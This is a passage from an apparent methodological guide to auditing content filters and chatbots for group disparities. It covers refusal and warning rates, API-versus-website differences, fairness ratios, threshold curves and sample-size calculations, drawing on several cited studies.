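The researchers replaced names to keep the models from simply recalling the shows. This only partly worked, because some nicknames and misspelled names stayed in the synopses, and a plot can identify a show without any names. GPT-4 identified the opening episode of *Game of Thrones* and responded that it could not copy copyrighted scenes. It also likened another synopsis to the backstory of *The Flash*.

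43 of GPT-4's responses contained "copyright" or a phrase such as "cannot fulfill", but 34 of them still included a script. Some of the other nine cited the length of the task as a problem. A refusal based on copyright or length doesn't show whether the content is acceptable, so the auditor should record the stated reason, though a model's explanation may be unreliable.

If the filter is a language model, its recall of particular works can confound the audit when one group's works are more famous than the other's. An auditor can check for this by giving the model a passage without the title and asking it to name the work. If the gap between groups is about the same for works the model identifies and works it doesn't, recall is unlikely to explain the gap.

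### Four hundred books by title

Some audits rely entirely on a model's recall of a work. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six language models about each of 400 books, giving them only the title and author, much as the Mason City school district had done. According to the American Library Association's records for 2000 to 2023, someone had formally asked a US school or library to restrict or remove half of the books. The other 200 had no such challenge in those records. They came from bestseller lists and the literary canon, and matched the challenged books by period and genre.

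The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast. In February 2026, the researchers asked each model 17 questions about each book, which produced 40,800 answers. They asked for a plot summary in some questions and posed as a teacher, parent or 13-year-old in others.

| Answers that contained | Challenged books | Comparison books | Difference in points |
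|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.12 |
| Warning language | 44.6% | 33.3% | 11 |
| A mention of sexual content | 87.5% | 44.5% | 43 |

The models refused only 30 times, 27 of them for challenged books. An audit that recorded only refusals would have found almost nothing. Warnings were far more common, and the gap in warning rates between the two sets of books ranged from 8 points for Claude to 15 for Gemini.

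Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusal to warning. The models' answers all date from one month, so they show that warnings were much more common than refusals but cannot show a change over time. The models were also only discussing books, and they might refuse more often if asked to write a similar scene.

A gap in warnings is harder to interpret than a gap in refusals, because a warning may accurately describe the book. The researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", and a manual check of a tenth of the answers agreed with the automatic coding 94 percent of the time. They estimate that about 65 percent of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with about 5 percent of the others. A model that correctly described both *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which is in the challenged set, and *Pride and Prejudice*, which is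 in the comparison set, would therefore produce a gap.

The gap also depended on how the question was worded. It was largest, at 19 points, when the researchers asked why the book had been challenged or restricted, a question that invites the model to list objectionable content. There was no significant gap when they asked for the "most controversial or explicit scenes".

The study compared challenged books with unchallenged ones, so it does not show how the models treat different groups of authors. An auditor could sort the same books by author group and repeat the analysis, but would need to read the books or find reliable descriptions to judge which warnings were justified.

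### Recording warnings, refusals and blanks

An auditor needs a fixed set of outcomes before seeing any results. The following set covers most filters and chatbots.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pass | The user gets the complete text without comment |
| Warning | The user gets the complete text with a caution |
| Partial answer | The chatbot adds a disclaimer or leaves something out, then answers |
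| Refusal | The chatbot declines the request |
| Flag | The filter marks the text as violating its policy |
| Blank | No usable result comes back |

It is better to report warnings separately than to count them with flags and refusals, because a reader can ignore a warning and still read the text, which is impossible if the text is blocked. A warning may still do harm if a school uses the chatbot to decide which books to remove.

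Researchers often discard refusals before analysing a model's other answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a bias audit. They asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts concerned social situations, such as renting someone a room, and the other practical decisions, such as housing assistance. Two of the models never refused. On the social prompts, the third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 for Americans. On the practical prompts, it refused 58 times for North Koreans and 33 for Americans.

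Dropping the refusals removed this disparity from the data. Putting them back did not help, because most of the seven tools used to measure bias either treated a polite refusal as unbiased or flagged nearly everything. On one tool, answers about North Koreans had scored 2.16 times as high for bias as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, which made Llama's treatment of the group it refused more often look better. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers.

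They also found that the style of an apostrophe could hide most of the gap in refusal rates. Their program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. Llama had used a curly apostrophe in 20 refusals about North Koreans, so the program counted them as ordinary answers. This miscount lowered the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. In the first set, however, completed answers about Americans were more likely to open with a disclaimer about being an AI (28 of 160, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans). All the refusals came from a single model, so the size of the disparity may not apply to other models.

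Blank results need the same care. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on literary and linguistic questions. They scored missing outputs as zero in the main results, then recalculated some scores without the failures so readers could see how much they mattered. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable answers but counts them, and repeats the analysis with each question's most common answer filled in. In a filter audit the most common result is usually a pass, so filling in blanks this way could hide a disparity.

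Suppose an auditor tests 200 acceptable songs from each of two groups, A and B. The filter flags 10 songs in each group, but returns no result for 5 of group A's songs and 30 of group B's.

| Treatment of blanks | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Counted as passes | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Counted as flags | 7.5% | 20.0% |

Reporting all three rows shows how much the conclusion depends on the blanks. The auditor should also resubmit the songs that returned no result. A network failure will usually disappear, but a song that repeatedly gets no result is probably being blocked. Language models sometimes refuse to judge a text at all. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini to assess how heavily chatbots had moderated their answers, but Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety.

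### The developer interface and the product

Most audits use a developer interface (API) that lets a program send thousands of texts to a model or filter. The public uses a website or app, which may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chat products can contain extra moderation filters and hidden instructions.

Mahomed and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface to imitate ChatGPT. In late 2023 the ChatGPT website responded to a suspected violation by either highlighting the text in orange with a warning or hiding it behind a red notice. The moderation endpoint's scores and yes-or-no flags did not show which response a user would have seen. In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), one of the researchers, Sorelle Friedler, said that 69 percent of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters", but some of them might have received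 only an orange warning.

In October 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues compared the website and the developer interface by submitting the same 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both. Two human annotators, working together, and two language models judged which answer was more heavily moderated. The table shows the number of statements for which each judge saw a difference.

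| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: developer interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: developer interface stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites were consistently stricter. The human judgements barely support this, since the difference was only two statements for each chatbot, which could easily be chance. For ChatGPT, Claude's judgements showed a huge difference and the human judgements showed almost none, so the result depends mostly on whether Claude or humans judged the answers. An auditor who uses a language model to code outcomes should check its decisions against human ones for both groups.

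There is better evidence that the two routes give different results in general. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. Answers from the websites were on average 3.4 percentage points less accurate. Repeated answers also agreed less often on the websites, 94.8 percent of the time compared with 96.9 percent through the developer interface.

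The route also changed which model did better on a test of social bias. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 percent and GPT 5.3 Instant 91.5 percent through the developer interface, but on the website they scored 90.8 and 93.9 percent. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the developer requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the differences in accuracy barely changed. They did not test content filters and could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same model. Their results are a reason to test the website itself, but they do not show that it blocks more than the developer interface.

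Testing a whole catalogue through a website is rarely practical. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that pace, testing a novel split into 160 passages, with 20 calls for each, would take 64 hours. Lipphardt and colleagues could not automate the websites and had to enter every statement by hand. A company's terms of service may also forbid automation.

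A reasonable compromise is to run every work through the developer interface and, during the same days, a random sample from each group through the product. If the two routes show clearly different gaps between the groups, the product result is the better guide to what users experience. Either result can become outdated when the company changes its policy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues address this with a system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. An auditor could do the same on a smaller scale by rerunning a fixed sample of passages from both groups every month.

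## Measuring the gap between groups

Once an auditor has a pass or a flag for every acceptable work, the simplest summaries of the gap are a difference and a ratio between the groups' false positive rates:

difference = rate for group B − rate for group A

ratio = rate for group B ÷ rate for group A

These measures can rank the same filters in opposite orders. In the four-fifths example, the strict filter's rates of 10 and 30 percent give a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 3. The lenient filter's rates of 1 and 6 percent give a difference of 5 points and a ratio of 6. If each group submitted 1,000 acceptable songs, the strict filter would block 200 more of B's songs than of A's, and the lenient filter would block 50 more. The strict filter would wrongly block more songs overall, but a larger share of the lenient filter's mistakes would fall on group B.

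Researchers disagree about whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that differences understate disparities when the outcome is rare. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) also favours ratios unless the application gives a specific reason not to. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences, because ratios are sensitive to imbalances in the data and easy to misread.

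Differences and ratios are both useful for comparing a filter's error rates between groups, but each can mislead. A difference of two percentage points matters little between rates of 40 and 42 percent, but much more between 1 and 3 percent. A ratio of very low rates can rest on a handful of errors. When Proebsting and colleagues audited short television summaries, one ratio of 78 came from a single wrong flag. If the filter never wrongly flags the comparison group, the ratio can't be calculated. Differences become uninformative when a filter flags nearly everything, because the rates for both groups are close to 100 percent. An auditor should therefore publish both rates and the number of flags behind them, so that readers can calculate either measure.

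### When the average includes the group

Proebsting and colleagues used a different ratio, which they call speech suppression:

speech suppression = the group's false positive rate ÷ the false positive rate for all acceptable texts

A value of 1 means the filter wrongly flags the group's texts as often as texts in general. Dividing by the overall rate makes it easier to compare services that make different numbers of mistakes. But the overall rate includes the group's own texts, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

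Suppose a group accounts for half of the acceptable texts. The filter wrongly flags 20 percent of the group's texts and 10 percent of the others, so the overall rate is 15 percent. Speech suppression is 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33, although the filter wrongly flags the group's texts twice as often as everyone else's. A group this large could never score above 2, even if the filter made no mistakes about anyone else.

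Anyone who knows the group's share of the acceptable texts, p, can undo the dilution. With S for speech suppression:

ratio to everyone else = S × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × S)

In the example, this gives 1.33 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.67) = 2. The correction is small for a small group. It matters most when an audit ranks groups of different sizes, because the uncorrected ratio understates the gap most for the largest groups.

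### Median scores

Some services return only a score. For these, Proebsting and colleagues compared the medians of the texts' highest category scores:

ratio of medians = median score of the group's acceptable texts ÷ median score of all acceptable texts

A median describes the middle of a group, but a filter flags the texts with the highest scores. If two groups have medians of 0.01 and 0.03, the ratio is 3, but a typical text from either group scores far below any likely threshold. A group can also have a low median and still be wrongly flagged often. On the audit's newer data, OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave acceptable texts about non-Christian religions a median score 0.57 times the overall median, but wrongly flagged them 4.35 times as often as the average text.

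The published counts suggest why. Most of these 243 acceptable texts were film and television synopses, which the endpoint seldom flagged. Another 39 were texts OpenAI had collected to test its own filter. The endpoint wrongly flagged 23 of them, which made up about two-thirds of the group's wrong flags but barely affected the median.

### Curves across all thresholds

The gap also depends on the threshold. The table gives false positive rates for an invented filter at five settings.

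| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40% | 48% | 8 points | 1.2 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.8 points | 5.0 |

The ratio between the groups is modest in the first row and fivefold in the last, so an auditor who checked only one threshold could misjudge the disparity. Plotting each group's rate as a curve across all thresholds avoids this problem. If the curves cross, the filter burdens one group more at some thresholds and the other more at the rest.

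Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found that the choice of threshold changed how fair real services looked. They compared how often each service flagged online comments about different groups, counting correct flags as well as wrong ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed the gaps between groups for Perspective and widened them for Google's service. At 0.5, Google's service had almost no gap, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the other three services did. Its gap may have been small because it flagged so many comments about every group.

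Researchers at Jigsaw proposed ways to reduce a whole curve to one number. For acceptable texts, the average equality gap that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, defined is:

average equality gap = 0.5 − the probability that a random acceptable text from outside the group scores higher than a random acceptable text from the group

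The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is 0 when the two texts are equally likely to score higher. If the group's text scores higher in 70 percent of such pairs and the other text scores higher in the remaining 30 percent, the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

The average equality gap covers thresholds that no operator would choose, and it can be small even when the disparity at the threshold in use is large. Suppose all of group A's songs score 0.45, while half of group B's score 0.15 and the other half 0.75. The average equality gap is 0, but at a threshold of 0.70 the filter flags half of B's songs and none of A's. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one of their simulations, a group's scores had the usual mean but a wider spread, and none of their five measures detected the difference.

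Another of their measures is the probability that a violating text from outside the group scores higher than an acceptable text from the group. If this probability is low, the operator cannot solve the problem by moving the threshold, because a threshold that catches violating texts from outside the group will also flag the group's acceptable texts. The measure requires reliable examples of violating texts, which age-rated synopses do not provide.

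### An audit of five services

Proebsting and colleagues tested 2024 versions of Perspective and of the text moderation services from Google and OpenAI. They also tested Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained as a filter, and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, using a moderation prompt the company had published. The older type of data consisted of about 544,000 comments, tweets and similar short texts. The "generative AI" data consisted of 23,722 film plots, television synopses and OpenAI test texts.

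The table shows each service's highest ratio among nine identity groups. The last column gives the false positive rate for all acceptable generative-AI texts.

| Service and measure | Highest ratio, older data | Highest ratio, generative-AI data | Overall rate, generative-AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flags | 2.19 (non-Christian) | 5.05 (men) | 3% |
| Llama Guard, flags | 2.33 (white) | 2.35 (non-Christian) | 6% |
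| Anthropic, flags | 1.97 (white) | 2.96 (men) | 8% |
| OpenAI, median scores | 3.26 (non-Christian) | 1.88 (women) | – |
| Google, median scores | 1.20 (non-Christian) | 3.58 (non-Christian) | – |
| Perspective, median scores | 1.58 (LGBT) | 1.22 (men) | – |

OpenAI's endpoint has the highest ratio for texts about men, even though it wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the acceptable ones, compared with 25 percent for Claude. Claude's ratio is lower only because it also made more mistakes on the other texts.

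Dilution also affects the comparison between groups. On the generative-AI data, OpenAI's ratio was 2.95 for women and 5.05 for men. But texts about women made up 13 percent of that data, and texts about men only 3 percent. If each group's share of the acceptable texts was similar to its share of the data, the endpoint flagged texts about women about 4.2 times as often as all other texts, and texts about men about 5.9 times as often.

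Proebsting and colleagues describe Perspective as the best performer, and its ratios are close to 1. But these are all ratios of medians, which cannot be compared with ratios of false positive rates. For OpenAI, the two kinds of ratio differ widely on the same texts. Google's ratio of 3.58 needs caution for a different reason, because its service scores texts for subjects such as health, politics and religion as well as for violence and abuse. It gave texts about non-Christian religions high scores for "Religion & Belief". Those scores may accurately describe the subject, and an operator need not block a text because of them.

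One of the paper's figures must be wrong. It reports an overall false positive rate of 0.6 for Claude on the older data and a rate 1.97 times as high for one group, which would mean that more than 100 percent of that group's texts were flagged. Judging by the published counts, the overall rate was probably about half the reported 0.6.

### Why texts about men had such a high ratio

The high ratio for men is surprising, since most concern about filters is about minorities. Much of the ratio's size probably comes from pooling different kinds of text. Of the 784 generative-AI texts about men, 384 were OpenAI test texts, 330 were film plots and only 70 were television synopses.

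The published counts imply that OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 14 percent of acceptable OpenAI test texts, 7 percent of acceptable film plots and 0.3 percent of the shortest television summaries. The television summaries bring the overall rate down to 3 percent, but hardly any of them are tagged as being about men. Even if the endpoint had wrongly flagged texts about men at the average rate for their source, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 10 percent of them, about three times the overall rate.

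The results for films alone support this explanation. With PG-13 films counted as acceptable, the endpoint's highest ratio for any group was 1.64, for films about non-Christian religions, so the ratio for men was at most that. This smaller figure is the one for stories. The tagging method may have added to the problem in the OpenAI test texts, because the word list for men included "incel" and several sexual swear words as well as "father" and "son".

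### Identity or genre?

Even within films, a filter may flag one group more often for reasons other than identity. The films about men came partly from lists of films about kings and princes, which probably include many wars and murders. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 12 percent of acceptable action films and 2 percent of other acceptable films, whoever they are about. If 60 percent of the acceptable films about men and 15 percent of those about women are action films, the filter will wrongly flag 8 percent of the first group and 3.5 percent of the second. That is a ratio of 2.3, even though gender has no effect on the filter's decisions.

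Proebsting and colleagues did not match plots across groups or control for genre. They concede that the synopses for different groups differ in content, so the groups' identities may not be the only cause of the over-flagging. They also argue that these differences are part of what they wanted to assess. Their ratios therefore measure how much stories about a group are over-flagged, but not how the filters would treat the same plot with different characters. Since they have published their data, another team could add each film's genre from a catalogue and compare groups within genres.

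### What the regression adds

Proebsting and colleagues also ran regressions on the acceptable texts. The predictors included the nine identity tags, the length of the text, whether it came from the generative-AI data, and whether a slur or slang term had led to its tag. The table shows the results for some of the tags as odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of a wrong flag were twice as high for texts with the tag as for otherwise similar texts without it.

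| Texts about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| White people | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Women | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Men | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| LGBT people | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Straight people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The consistently high values for non-Christian religions are the regression's strongest result. The ratio for men no longer stands out, and women have higher odds with all three services.

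About 96 percent of the audit's texts were of the older type, so these figures mainly describe comments and tweets. The single yes-or-no variable for generative-AI data also combines OpenAI's test texts with television summaries, although their error rates differ greatly. The regression results for score-based services were less consistent. Google's service gave lower scores to acceptable texts about men, white, non-white, straight and LGBT people, and Perspective gave lower scores to texts about women and non-white people.

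### The same sentences with different identity words

An older dataset, the templates that Dixon and colleagues built, is a better test of identity words. On the harmless sentences, OpenAI's ratio for flags was 3.59 for LGBT terms, 1.83 for terms for straight people, 0.1 for non-Christian religions and 0 for the other six groups.

OpenAI had trained its endpoint on similar templates, which probably explains the zeros. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that the endpoint would ignore the same identities in a story. The high ratios come from rare mistakes. The endpoint wrongly flagged 79, or about 1 percent, of the harmless sentences with LGBT terms, compared with about 0.3 percent of all the harmless sentences. Terms for straight people also had a raised ratio, so the endpoint may have reacted partly to any mention of sexual orientation.

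Other services had larger absolute gaps. Claude's ratio for white identity terms was 5.15. Judging from the counts, it blocked about a third of the harmless sentences with those terms, compared with 6 percent of all harmless sentences. Llama Guard flagged about half of the harmless sentences with non-white terms, but its ratio was only 1.75 because it also flagged more than a quarter of all harmless sentences.

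### Which policy category each group triggered

Some services report which part of their policy a text seems to violate. Proebsting and colleagues found that the categories differed between groups.

| Texts about | Category with unusually high scores or flags | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Self-harm | OpenAI, Llama Guard |
| Disability | Health | Google |
| LGBT and straight people | Sexual content | OpenAI, Llama Guard, Google |
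| Non-Christian religions | Hate | OpenAI, Llama Guard |
| Men | Violence and hate, sexual content | Llama Guard |
| Women, white and non-white people | Violence | OpenAI |

The researchers attribute these patterns to stereotypes and to associations between words in the models' training data. This is plausible, but the plots may also differ between groups. For example, the disability group includes films about mental disorders, some of which may portray suicide. An auditor can use the categories to decide which flagged works to read first.

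For each service, the researchers examined 50 generative-AI texts that it had wrongly flagged or scored highly. Violence was a common theme, appearing in 32 of the 50 texts for Claude, 30 for Google, 29 for OpenAI, 24 for Perspective and 11 for Llama Guard. Many were synopses of ordinary television crime and action stories. Most of the texts for Llama Guard fitted none of the researchers' categories, including one in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings out of a park.

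### Measurements of newer systems

Newer studies have tested later models, but with isolated sentences rather than stories or songs. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate-speech filters. They used 421 templates, each of which named seven groups in turn, and calculated:

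excess error = average over all templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Unlike the speech suppression measure, this one leaves the group out of the baseline it is compared with, so the group's own errors don't dilute the gap.

Differences in sentence wording explained most of the gaps in false positives between groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences built from identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. The matched comparison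 isolates the effect of the identity term, but a songwriter who uses a reclaimed slur would still face the higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash also missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. An audit that measured only false positives would not detect this lack of protection.

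Reclaimed slurs are also difficult for other systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose models and models built for moderation on such language, and found that their agreement with human judgements was close to chance and often below it. Most models did worst on the n-word. The models built for moderation were not reliably better than the general-purpose ones.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Llama Guard and two other open filters, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, on sentences from web pages.

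| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

All three filters flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, by ratios of about 1.3 to 1.8. But these are raw flag rates for sentences that had all already failed at least one filter for cleaning training data. The sentences weren't matched across groups, and their content probably differed. For example, Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26 percent for other regions. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary also flagged 99 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so many of them may have come from pornographic pages.

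Human judgements suggest that many of the flags were unnecessary. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 percent of the content that the three filters flagged. That figure is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The students were also asked whether to remove each sentence from training data, and a sentence worth keeping there may still violate a chatbot's content policy.

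## How many works an audit needs

Any two samples of songs will differ a little in how often a filter flags them, even if the filter treats both groups alike. A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. An auditor who follows this rule will still report a gap in about 5 percent of audits where no real gap exists.

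An audit can also miss a gap that exists. Statistical power is the probability that an audit of a given size detects a gap of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing a gap of that size.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5 percent of group A's acceptable songs and 10 percent of group B's. An auditor who tests 100 from each group will see 5 and 10 flags on average, but could easily see 7 and 8 by chance. The table shows how power, the probability of detecting a real difference, grows with the size of the audit.

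| Acceptable songs tested per group | Probability of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 48% |
| 435 | 80% |
| 582 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With 100 songs per group, the audit would usually miss a filter that makes twice as many mistakes about group B.

### Only acceptable works count

Songs that the reference standard rejects add nothing to a comparison of false positive rates. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, build this into their formulas. For n works of all kinds and a false positive rate r, the variance of the estimated rate is:

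variance = r × (1 − r) ÷ (n × share of works that are acceptable)

If a panel accepts 70 percent of the hip-hop songs and 90 percent of the country songs, the auditor has to collect about 622 hip-hop songs and 484 country songs to end up with 435 acceptable ones in each group.

Singh and colleagues show how many people an audit can need, using a model that predicts whether Americans have a high income. Detecting a 9-point gap between Black and white people in how often the model predicted a high income took 855 people. Detecting an 11-point gap in the true positive rate took 1,379, even though the gap was larger, because that rate counts only people who did have a high income.

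### Comparing two separate groups

For two unpaired groups of equal size with false positive rates a and b, the formula that Singh and colleagues give becomes:

works per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5 percent significance test that allows for a gap in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from 80 percent power. With rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives 432 works in each group. A common refinement, which sets the significance threshold as if both groups had the average rate of 7.5 percent, gives 435 and is used in the next table.

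| Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap | Acceptable works per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 199 |
| 1% | 6% | 5 points | 211 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 435 |
| 8% | 12% | 4 points | 882 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2,319 |

An accurate filter needs more works to audit than an inaccurate one. If the error rate is 10 percent for one group and 20 percent for another, an audit can detect the difference with 199 works per group. Detecting a difference between 1 and 2 percent takes more than ten times as many.

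One group's works are often scarce. When the rates are 5 and 10 percent, an auditor who can find only 350 acceptable works from group B can make up for the shortage with 774 from group A. With 300 from group B, the auditor needs about 2,570 from group A, and with 282 or fewer, no number of works from group A is enough.

The calculation needs a guess at the two rates, which can come from an earlier audit or a small pilot. It also assumes that any gap above zero matters. An auditor who would tolerate a gap of 2 points needs about 1,200 works per group to show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds that limit.

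### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

Pairs need a different calculation, whether the auditor made them by altering one feature of a text or by matching two existing works. Suppose the filter treats pairs of acceptable songs as follows.

| | A's song flagged | A's song passed |
|---|---|---|
| B's song flagged | 2% | 8% |
| B's song passed | 3% | 87% |

The false positive rates are again 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B. The filter flags only the B song in 8 percent of pairs and only the A song in 3 percent. These discordant pairs account for the whole gap of 8 − 3 = 5 points, because pairs in which the filter flags both songs or neither affect both rates equally.

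McNemar's test uses this fact. Let b be the number of pairs in which the filter flags only B's song, and c the number in which it flags only A's:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If the filter favours neither group, each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, and z will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. With 27 pairs in one direction and 10 in the other, z = 17 ÷ √37 = 2.8 and p is about 0.005.

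With d for the share of pairs that are discordant and g for the gap, the number of pairs needed for 80 percent power is:

pairs = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

All three rows of the next table have rates of 5 and 10 percent.

| Only B's song flagged | Only A's song flagged | Pairs needed | Discordant pairs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 438 | 61 |
| 8% | 3% | 343 | 38 |
| 6% | 1% | 218 | 15 |

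The first row describes random pairs, which are no better than separate groups. With good matching, the filter is more likely to treat the two songs in a pair alike, so fewer pairs get different results for irrelevant reasons and the gap is easier to detect. Matching reduces the number of songs needed only if the auditor can find enough good matches.

The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess in advance. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test based on primary and surrogate endpoints* (2026) addresses this problem in clinical trials, where researchers can check the share partway through without learning which treatment is ahead. An auditor could run the first 100 pairs, have a colleague report only how many were discordant, and recalculate the total number of pairs needed. This is safer than testing for a gap after every batch and stopping at the first significant result, which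 raises the false alarm rate far above 5 percent.

The formula for z is approximate when there are few discordant pairs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities. With 15 discordant pairs, a split of 12 to 3 is significant (p = 0.035) and 11 to 4 is not (p = 0.12). The exact test is conservative, so an auditor who plans to use it should collect somewhat more than 218 pairs in the last case. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) recommends the mid-p test, which loses less power but doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. A split of 7 to 1 gives p = 0.070 with the exact test and p = 0.039 with the mid-p test, so the auditor should choose a test before seeing the results.

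In the invented audit of 150 matched pairs, the filter flagged 18 hip-hop songs and 12 country songs. McNemar's test also requires the number of pairs in which it flagged both songs. If there were six such pairs, the filter flagged only the hip-hop song in 12 pairs and only the country song in 6, and the exact p-value is 0.24. The gap would be significant on the exact test only if all 12 flagged country songs had flagged partners, which would make the split 6 to 0.

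The same reasoning gives the smallest gap that a set of pairs can reliably detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares methods for answering questions about videos, uses an approximation that amounts to:

smallest gap detected with 80% power ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant pairs ÷ number of pairs)

With 150 pairs, 12 percent of them discordant, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect is about 8 points, twice the gap it found. The video study compared two kinds of change using the same number of questions. A gain of 3.0 points from one was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from the other, because fewer answers changed in the first comparison.

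In the label experiment with 50 lyrics and ten runs of each version, the auditor should combine the runs for each song by subtracting the share flagged under the country label from the share flagged under the rap label. This leaves 50 differences to analyze, not 500, so limited money is usually better spent on new works than on extra runs. Proebsting and colleagues sent each text to each service only once, partly because of the cost.

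### Ten songs by the same artist

These calculations assume that every work is independent of the others. Ten songs by one rapper share a vocabulary, favourite subjects and perhaps a producer, so if the filter flags one, it is more likely to flag the rest. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of songs per artist and ρ is the within-artist correlation. The correlation is 0 if the filter treats songs by the same artist no more alike than other songs in the group, and 1 if it always treats an artist's songs the same way. With ten songs per artist and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the auditor needs 435 × 2.8 = 1,218 songs per group.

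| Songs per artist | Design effect | Songs needed per group | Artists needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 435 | 435 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 609 | 203 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1,218 | 122 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 4,698 | 94 |

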